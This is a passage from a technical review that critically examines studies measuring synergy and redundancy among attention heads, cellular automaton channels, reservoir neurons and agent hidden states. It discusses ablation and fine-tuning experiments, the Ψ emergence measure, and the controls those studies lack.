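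Researchers could test this explanation by pairing heads from different responses or by repeating the analysis with CCS, both described earlier. A simpler check would be to compare each head's rank with its storage and with its average correlation with other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report none of these checks.

### Switching off and disturbing heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues next tested whether synergistic heads matter to a model's behavior. They switched off an increasing share of the heads, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with doing so in random order.

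They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the intact and damaged models' next-token probabilities. At each step, both models received the text the intact model had written, so an early difference could not grow into a completely different response. Suppose the intact model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the damaged model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23 nats, even though both models still give the first word the higher probability. The divergence therefore measures how much a model's behaviour changes, but not whether it gets worse.

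In all four models, removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed behaviour more than removing them in random order. The experiment included five runs of random removal but none that removed the most redundant heads first.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of 25% of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They added noise to both the weights that help determine which tokens a head attends to and the weights that write its output into the token's vector. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic heads, less with randomly chosen heads, and least with the most redundant ones.

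These results are compatible with synergistic heads integrating information, but they would also make sense if the ranking mainly found heads that are unlike any others. If a model lost such a head, no other head could replace it. The lost information would be unique to that head, although MMI would count much of it as synergy.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say that redundant heads should matter less because redundancy makes a system robust. Redundancy does protect a model that loses one of several copies of the same information, but the noise experiment disturbed a quarter of all heads at once, so it could easily have damaged several copies. The small effect may instead mean that many of these heads do little.

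Other research shows that such heads are common. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compared 12 ways of scoring inactivity and found that, on average, more than 12% of attention heads are inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads that direct much of their attention to the marker at the beginning of the text contribute little to predictions, especially in deeper layers. Developers can remove many of them while maintaining performance.

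An inactive head could still rank as highly redundant. Mutual information does not depend on the scale of a variable, so tiny fluctuations in a head's norm count as much as large ones. If several inactive heads fluctuate together, for instance because their attention shifts slightly as the text gets longer, they will have a high Red→Red value. Removing inactive heads before ranking would show whether the difference between synergistic and redundant heads remains.

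### Training only some of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether training a model's synergistic heads improves it more than training other heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, five times in each of three conditions, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half.

They used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from worked solutions in the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In reinforcement learning, it generated eight answers per step to problems from the MATH training set, and the training method favoured answers that scored above their group's average. These runs lasted 5,000 steps.

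After reinforcement learning, the models with trained synergistic heads scored highest on MATH. Their advantage in Hedges' g was about 1.4 over models with trained random heads and about 5.0 over models with trained redundant heads. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among runs, with a correction for small samples. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers found no significant differences.

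The comparison with random heads is the less certain of the two. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 2.8. Correcting for two comparisons would make the result non-significant.

The difference between training synergistic heads and training redundant heads is much too large to be chance. But if scores varied by similar amounts in all three conditions, most of that difference is between the redundant heads and the random ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training only redundant heads works badly than that training synergistic heads works especially well. The poor result for redundant heads would not be surprising if many of them are inactive.

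Hedges' g is also a poor measure of practical benefit. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across runs, a g of 5 is a gain of only one percentage point.

Another weakness is how the researchers chose the scores. For each reinforcement learning run, they evaluated six checkpoints on MATH, between steps 2,500 and 5,000, and reported the best score, which will be partly luck. If the six scores differed only by independent random error, the highest would average 1.27 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The researchers scored all three conditions this way, so the method need not favour synergistic heads, but it would favour any condition whose scores fluctuate more between checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems would have avoided this bias.

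Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the lack of a difference under supervised fine-tuning by citing research suggesting that it encourages memorisation, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. This may be the reason, but the two experiments also used different training data. With five runs per group, a true difference as large as the 1.4 found under reinforcement learning would reach significance only about half the time. The results therefore do not establish that synergy matters for one kind of training and not the other.

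### A second study with the same measure

Zhang, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported similar results in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They analysed Qwen3-8B-Base while it solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They later expanded the study into *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, cited earlier.

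In Qwen3-8B-Base, synergistic heads were concentrated in layers 11 to 23, with mainly redundant heads in the layers before and after. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other models and found less regular patterns.

| Model | Location of the most synergistic heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | A broad range of early to middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate layers, alternating with redundant heads |
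| Gemma 3 12B | A broad internal region with a less clear boundary |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most synergistic heads vary in exact location but are consistently away from the outermost layers. This is a weaker claim than a core in the middle, and many different profiles would satisfy it. The first study's comparison of models makes such differences harder to see because it averages the heads in each layer and stretches every curve to the same range.

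The second study replicates the first with different prompts and no shared authors. It does not independently check the measurements, because Zhang and colleagues also used the norm of each head's output, a delay of one token, and a public implementation of ΦID. They report using the Gaussian estimator and MMI. If unrelated but persistent heads create false synergy in one study, they will do so in the other.

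The most important addition is the analysis of MLPs. In this analysis, the sharper peak described earlier appeared only when Zhang and colleagues included attention. Results again varied across the additional models, with a smooth transition in Qwen3-4B-Base and strong local fluctuations in Llama and Gemma. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention selects the relevant information and MLPs transform it. The result also means that the inverted U found in attention heads does not apply to every component of a model.

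### Rules and words in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues also looked for abstract information in the middle layers without using ΦID. They created short word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two sets of words with no overlap. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern. Each test sequence contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third example.

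For each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the pattern from what that layer adds to the last token's vector. They trained it on sequences from one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so recognising particular words could not help. The classifier was most accurate in internal layers, where activations for the two vocabularies also resembled each other more. A second classifier, which identified the last visible word, did not show the same rise in accuracy.

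Recognising an ABBA pattern requires comparing words, because neither word alone provides the information about whether two words match. The result is therefore evidence that middle layers perform the kind of computation the learned-integration explanation requires.

Random guessing among the six patterns would be right one time in six, but the three visible words of the last example narrow the possibilities to two, so a classifier could reach 50% accuracy without any information from the complete examples. The test also covers whole layers, so it does not show that the heads with high Syn→Syn are the ones that detect the patterns. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads within the same layer would test whether they are.

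### Removing heads on GSM8K

To test whether the synergistic heads matter for reasoning, Zhang and colleagues removed a growing number of heads and measured accuracy on GSM8K. They removed heads with the most synergistic first, with the most redundant first, or in random order. They tested Gemma 3 12B, three sizes of Qwen 3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing synergistic heads first reduced accuracy faster than removing redundant heads first, and typically faster than removing heads at random. This agrees with the noise experiment in the first study and extends its finding to another benchmark.

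Zhang and colleagues show the accuracies as curves but do not state them in the text. In the first version of the paper, they mention a "performance crash of up to 400 percent". Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so this number must refer to something else, which they do not explain.

The first version also makes two broader claims. One is that models undergo a "physical phase transition" when tasks become harder. Zhang and colleagues base this on ARC, a set of science questions with an easy and a challenging part. In a plot, the synergistic and redundant heads were mixed for the easy questions and separate for the challenging ones. Two levels of difficulty cannot establish a phase transition, because a sudden change and a gradual one would look the same.

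The other claim is that middle layers consume more energy, like the most active regions of the brain. The energy measure multiplies the relative length of a layer's vector by how much its direction has changed from the previous layer. It reflects how strongly the representation changes, not how much electricity or computation the layer uses. The layers of an ordinary transformer share one design and perform about the same number of operations per token.

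### Whether synergy or depth explains the damage

Both studies found that synergistic heads are mainly in the internal layers. Removing them therefore concentrates the damage at a particular depth, while removing random heads spreads it across the network. In a model with 32 layers of equal size, the top 25% of heads could fill eight complete layers. The difference between the effects of removing synergistic and random heads could come from the heads' position, or from concentrating the damage in a few layers.

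Redundant heads also cluster in particular layers, so clustering alone cannot explain why they matter less. Depth could explain it if middle layers are more important for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers and found that middle layers had a larger effect on later processing than outer layers. This effect remained when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt, and not while it generated the response. These experiments support the importance of the middle layers, but they did not measure synergy, so they are equally compatible with an explanation based on depth.

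The choice of benchmark also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing entire layers had little effect on most tasks and clearly damaged only multi-step mathematics, such as GSM8K and MATH. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the middle layers seemed dispensable in such studies because the tasks did not need integration. Their KL divergence experiment could test this, because it used all six prompt categories. If they are right, removing synergistic heads should disrupt abstract reasoning more than grammar correction.

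Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers when they removed individual heads. This prevents these unusual layers from determining the result, but it does not separate the effects of synergy and depth in the remaining layers. Neither study reports a control that removes randomly chosen heads, with the same number from each layer as in the synergistic group. The fine-tuning experiment needs the same control, because its random half also differed from the synergistic half in depth.

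A direct comparison would remove the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer in one condition and the less synergistic half in the other, so both conditions would remove the same number of heads at every depth. If removing the more synergistic heads still had a larger effect, depth could not explain the difference.

That would not yet show that the heads work together. To test this, a researcher could remove two heads separately and then both at once:

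| Relationship between two heads | Removing either one | Removing both |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Almost the full damage | The full damage |
| Redundant | Little damage | The full damage |
| Separate contributions | Part of the damage | Roughly the sum of the two parts |

These are idealised cases, and other heads may compensate for the removed ones. Still, if pairs with high Syn→Syn followed the first row more often than other pairs from the same layers, that would be much better evidence of learned integration than the current results. Both studies remove heads cumulatively, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

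### How later papers use the findings

In their 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas rightly limit the first study's claims to pairwise synergy, but they also write that the synergistic core is "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration". The experiments show that disturbing the core reduces accuracy in mathematics, but they do not compare tasks that demand integration with similar tasks that do not.

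Riedl and Rosas predict that the middle layers become indispensable when an answer depends on combining separate facts. Their example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They propose comparing how much damage the same ablation causes on such questions and on versions that use the same facts but do not require combining them.

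*Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) cites the middle-layer result as support for a theory of consciousness. It calls the pattern a "redundancy-synergy-redundancy sandwich" and compares it with the path from the senses through the brain's association areas to movement. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure anything that would indicate consciousness in a language model, and the similarity would be weak evidence for the theory if persistent, unrelated units produced the pattern in both brains and language models. Neither paper repeats the measurements in language models with another redundancy rule or another summary of a head's output.

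## Results from recurrent networks, reservoirs and cellular automata

Recurrent networks, reservoirs and cellular automata suit ΦID better than transformers because the present state, together with any new input or random choice, determines the next state. However, this holds only for the whole state, and researchers usually analyse less than that.

| System | What determines the next state | What researchers analysed |
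|---|---|---|
| Neural cellular automaton | The whole grid and the random choice of cells that update | Pairs of channels within one cell |
| Reservoir computer making a forecast | The whole reservoir | The forecast and each neuron separately |
| Agent with a recurrent hidden state | The hidden state and the next observation | Averages over two halves of the hidden state |

### Maintenance and repair in a cellular automaton

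For *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, researchers trained cellular automata to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell and to restore it after damage. Each cell has 16 channels. Four of them set its colour and transparency, and the other twelve have no assigned meaning. At each step, a small network uses the channels of each cell and its eight neighbours to calculate a change to that cell, which the cell applies with a probability of 80%.

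The researchers analysed eight independently trained automata after the lizard had finished growing, so their results cover maintenance and repair but not growth. They sorted each channel's values into eight bins and applied ΦID, with MMI and a lag of one step, to every pair of channels in each living cell. They tracked Red→Red, Syn→Syn and the average of Un1→Un1 and Un2→Un2.

During maintenance, Syn→Syn was about twice as large as unique storage, and Red→Red was an order of magnitude smaller than either. The researchers conclude that the channels combine integrated and specialised processing with almost no duplication.

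But MMI gives nearly the same proportions for channels that never interact. For two independent and equally persistent units, each unit's unique storage is exactly half of Syn→Syn, and Red→Red is zero. Bias from using eight bins also goes mainly to Syn→Syn.

After damage, all three quantities rose significantly across the eight automata, and automata trained to grow a butterfly, a fish and a dinosaur showed similar increases. The rise could reflect stronger coupling between channels, as the researchers suggest, or channels that become more predictable as the cells return to their normal states.

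The extra shapes make it unlikely that the result is specific to the lizard, but they do not rule out either source of false synergy. The researchers report no shuffled or mismatched series as a baseline for ΦID.

The study's main claim, that synergy fell and redundancy rose during repair, comes from PID, whereas synergy rose in the ΦID analysis. The PID sources are a cell's own state and the horizontal and vertical gradients around it, and the target is the cell's next change.

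The researchers also blocked small updates outside a circle around the damage. Repair was significantly worse when the circle's radius was 13 cells or less, but not when it was 14, where the circle contains about 74% of the living cells. This is good evidence that small updates far from the damage help with repair. It does not show that synergy helps, because blocking an update removes all the information it carries.

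### The emergence criterion Ψ

Analysing pairs of units cannot show whether a feature of the whole network, such as its output, depends on more than the units taken one at a time. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020. For a feature V calculated from the present state of n parts, with V′ as its next value,

Ψ = I(V;V′) − [I(X1;V′) + … + I(Xn;V′)]

The first term measures how well the feature predicts its own future, and the bracket adds up how well each part predicts that future. If Ψ is positive, the feature contains information about its future that the parts do not provide separately. Mediano and colleagues call such a feature causally emergent, where "causal" usually means predictive, as it does for the ΦID atoms.

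The link to ΦID is clearest when there are two parts and V is their whole state. Ψ is then the TDMI minus what each part says about the joint future, which leaves

Ψ = (Syn→Red + Syn→Un1 + Syn→Un2 + Syn→Syn) − (Red→Red + Red→Un1 + Red→Un2 + Red→Syn)

The first bracket is the system's emergence capacity. Mediano and colleagues divide it into downward causation (the first three atoms) and causal decoupling (Syn→Syn). They state that a system can have emergent features only if its emergence capacity is above zero.

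Ψ can be negative because of the second bracket. If 100 neurons all hold the same persistent bit and V is that bit, V gives 1 bit of information about its own future, but the neurons' separate contributions add up to 100 bits, so Ψ is −99. Synergy can be present even when Ψ is negative. In the worked Gaussian example, the atoms that start in Syn add up to 0.193 nats and those that start in Red add up to 0.318, so Ψ is −0.125. A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient for emergence but not necessary.

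Researchers can calculate Ψ for large networks without choosing a redundancy function, because it uses only ordinary mutual information. This avoids one problem with the MMI redundancy function. For two independent units, MMI gives an emergence capacity equal to the smaller of their storage values, whereas Ψ is zero when V is the whole state.

However, a different choice of V can make Ψ positive even when the parts do not interact. Suppose two unrelated bits each keep their value, and V records whether they match. V's current value determines its next value, but neither bit alone provides any information about V, so Ψ is 1 bit. The sum of two unrelated Gaussian units also has a positive Ψ, which is 0.31 nats when each unit has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. A positive Ψ shows that V depends on several parts, but not that those parts affect each other.

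### Evolved reservoir computers

A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed. Training adjusts only the readout, a set of weights that turns the neurons' activity into an output. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024) used reservoirs of 100 neurons to forecast six chaotic systems, including the Lorenz attractor. They based the connections on a map of the human brain. During a forecast, the reservoir received its own last prediction as input, so its present state alone determined the next one.

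An evolutionary algorithm adjusted five settings of each reservoir: the overall strength of the connections, their density, the strength of the input, a constant added to the input, and a penalty on large readout weights. Each population had 100 reservoirs and evolved for 3,000 generations. The algorithm repeatedly compared two reservoirs, randomly changed some of the worse one's settings and copied others from the better one. To measure emergence, Tolle and colleagues calculated Ψ with the forecast as V and the neurons as the parts.

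During selection for accurate forecasts, Ψ rose as the error fell. Selecting for high Ψ instead also reduced the error, apart from some temporary spikes. Reservoirs with random connections showed the same pattern, and brain-based connections gave no significant advantage in accuracy or emergence.

They then tested 4,000 random combinations of settings on each chaotic system. Forecasts with a positive Ψ were usually successful, with a median success rate above 80% for every system. Successful forecasts also usually had a positive Ψ in four of the six systems, but in the Lorenz system and one other, many had a Ψ of zero or below. These figures leave out reservoirs that never produced a successful forecast or never produced a positive Ψ.

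Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not prove that emergence improves forecasting, since a hidden variable could affect both. Connection strength is an obvious candidate. If it makes all the neurons' activity vary together, redundancy lowers Ψ and the readout also has fewer distinct signals to use.

Their most useful control was to shuffle the trained readout weights among the neurons, which increased the error and greatly reduced Ψ. In the reservoir evolved for high Ψ, Ψ was nearly always positive with the trained readout and never positive with the shuffled one. The result therefore depends on the trained readout as well as the reservoir's activity.

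A high Ψ for good forecasts does not show that the neurons compute something together, because it may come from how the readout combines them. A trained readout can combine neurons so that the signals they share cancel out, which leaves an output only weakly related to any single neuron. Shuffling the readout weights brings the shared signals back.

Tolle and colleagues also tested whether selecting reservoirs for emergence helps them forecast systems they did not evolve on. These reservoirs did as well as or better than reservoirs selected for accuracy in some cases, and worse in others.

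### Tracking and maximising Ψ during training

Other studies have measured Ψ in representations that a network learns. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses a learned summary of a reservoir's state as V and divides Ψ at each stage of training by its absolute value at the first stage. *Invariance before structure* (2026) adds back the redundancy that pairs of units share, but Ψ usually remains negative in large networks because many units share the same information. Both studies therefore interpret changes in Ψ rather than its sign.

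A rise in a negative Ψ need not mean more synergy. Suppose V carries 0.5 nats of information about its own future and each of 100 units carries 0.02 nats about it, so that Ψ is 0.5 − 100 × 0.02 = −1.5. If training halves the information each unit carries and leaves V's self-prediction unchanged, Ψ rises to −0.5. The units could have become less redundant, more synergistic or both. Reporting the two terms of Ψ separately would at least show which one changed.

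According to Riedl and Rosas, recent work has used Ψ as a differentiable training objective. Gradient-based training can then adjust the function that produces V to maximize Ψ, so researchers do not have to choose a feature in advance. But a network trained this way could achieve a high Ψ by combining persistent units that are unrelated, as the example of the two matching bits shows. Testing the learned feature on units taken from separate runs would reveal this.

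### Networks that learn several tasks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, studied how the tasks a network learns affect its synergy. All their results, including those for recurrent networks, use PID rather than ΦID. They repeated the calculations with two redundancy rules, Williams and Beer's and MMI.

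In the first experiments, small feedforward networks learned either to copy one of two input bits or to calculate their XOR. Removing the most synergistic neurons reduced accuracy more than removing the least synergistic ones, especially for XOR. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, increased redundancy and made the networks less sensitive to later damage.

Proca and colleagues then trained agents in a simulated 3D environment, where the walls around an agent indicated which way to go for a reward. Synergy increased when the task changed from an XOR of two walls to an XOR of three, although the agents did not fully learn the harder task. Synergy did not increase when the reward was further away. This suggests that synergy depends on how many sources an agent has to combine, not just on learning something new.

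Proca and colleagues trained the recurrent networks on pairs of decision tasks, either one after the other or both together. Each task required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The two tasks in a pair used either the same set of inputs or different sets.

| Inputs of the two tasks | One task after the other | Both tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar synergy and accuracy | Similar synergy and accuracy |
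| Different | Lower synergy, with some forgetting of the first task | Higher synergy and accuracy |

Among networks that learned both tasks together, synergy was higher when the inputs differed. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports flexible learning across sources. They also note that a network may simply need to encode more information to remember two different tasks.

The choice of redundancy rules makes the finding harder to interpret. The researchers want to distinguish a network that uses separate neurons for each task from one that uses the same neurons jointly. However, both rules can produce false synergy between independent neurons when the target is a joint state, such as a whole layer. Separate neurons could therefore look synergistic even though the two rules agree.

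### ΦR in the hidden states of trained agents

Two studies calculated ΦR from the hidden states of trained networks. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Half the agents were feedforward and half had a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent layer that controls how much of its old state it keeps. Pigozzi and Levin used two training algorithms per task and ten runs for each combination.

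Pigozzi and Levin recorded 64 hidden activations during test episodes throughout training. They transformed each activation to make it approximately Gaussian, though 28.5% of units still failed a normality test. They then reduced the activations to two averages, using the same method as Pae's study, and applied ΦID to those averages.

It is not entirely clear which atoms they summed. They call the measure Φr but describe it as downward causation plus causal decoupling, which includes only four of the nine atoms in ΦR. Pae, who adapted their code, sums all nine.

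Pigozzi and Levin report that the measure, taken early in training, predicted an agent's final reward better than standard measures such as entropy or autocorrelation. That could make it a useful early indicator, even if integration does not cause the higher reward.

They also report that changes in ΦR "aligned" with long-term improvement in reward in most tasks. To calculate alignment, they fitted a linear model that predicts reward from ΦR's trajectory, then checked whether the trajectory moved in the direction the model associates with higher reward. Positive alignment therefore does not show that ΦR increases with learning. If reward rises steadily while ΦR falls steadily, the model predicts higher reward at lower ΦR, and the alignment is still positive.

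ΦR can fall, as it does in Pae's agent. The agent learns mainly to predict what it will perceive next and receives no reward. A GRU produces its slow vector, g, and a feedforward encoder produces its fast vector, z. Pae trained 30 agents and recorded ten episodes from each.

| Vector | Average ΦR |
|---|---|
| z, trained | 0.011 |
| g, trained | 1.42 |
| g, trained, with time steps shuffled | 0.009 |
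| g, untrained | 2.98 |

The difference between g and z is largely by design, as Pae notes, because only g has a memory. Training halved the ΦR of g, so the value mainly reflects the recurrent architecture rather than what the agent has learned. ΦR may have fallen because an untrained GRU changes very regularly whatever the agent perceives, which makes its next state easy to predict. Comparing the ratio of ΦR to the TDMI before and after training would show whether integration fell or only predictability did.

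Pae argues that learning changed the composition of ΦR instead. Syn→Syn went from negative to positive. When Pae then reversed which parts of the environment were noisy, Syn→Syn stayed about the same but downward causation changed. However, Pae calculated the atoms at each time step and took the median of each, and these medians need not add up to the median of the atoms' sum. If the code used MMI, Syn→Syn could also have turned positive because the two halves of g became less alike while each remained persistent.
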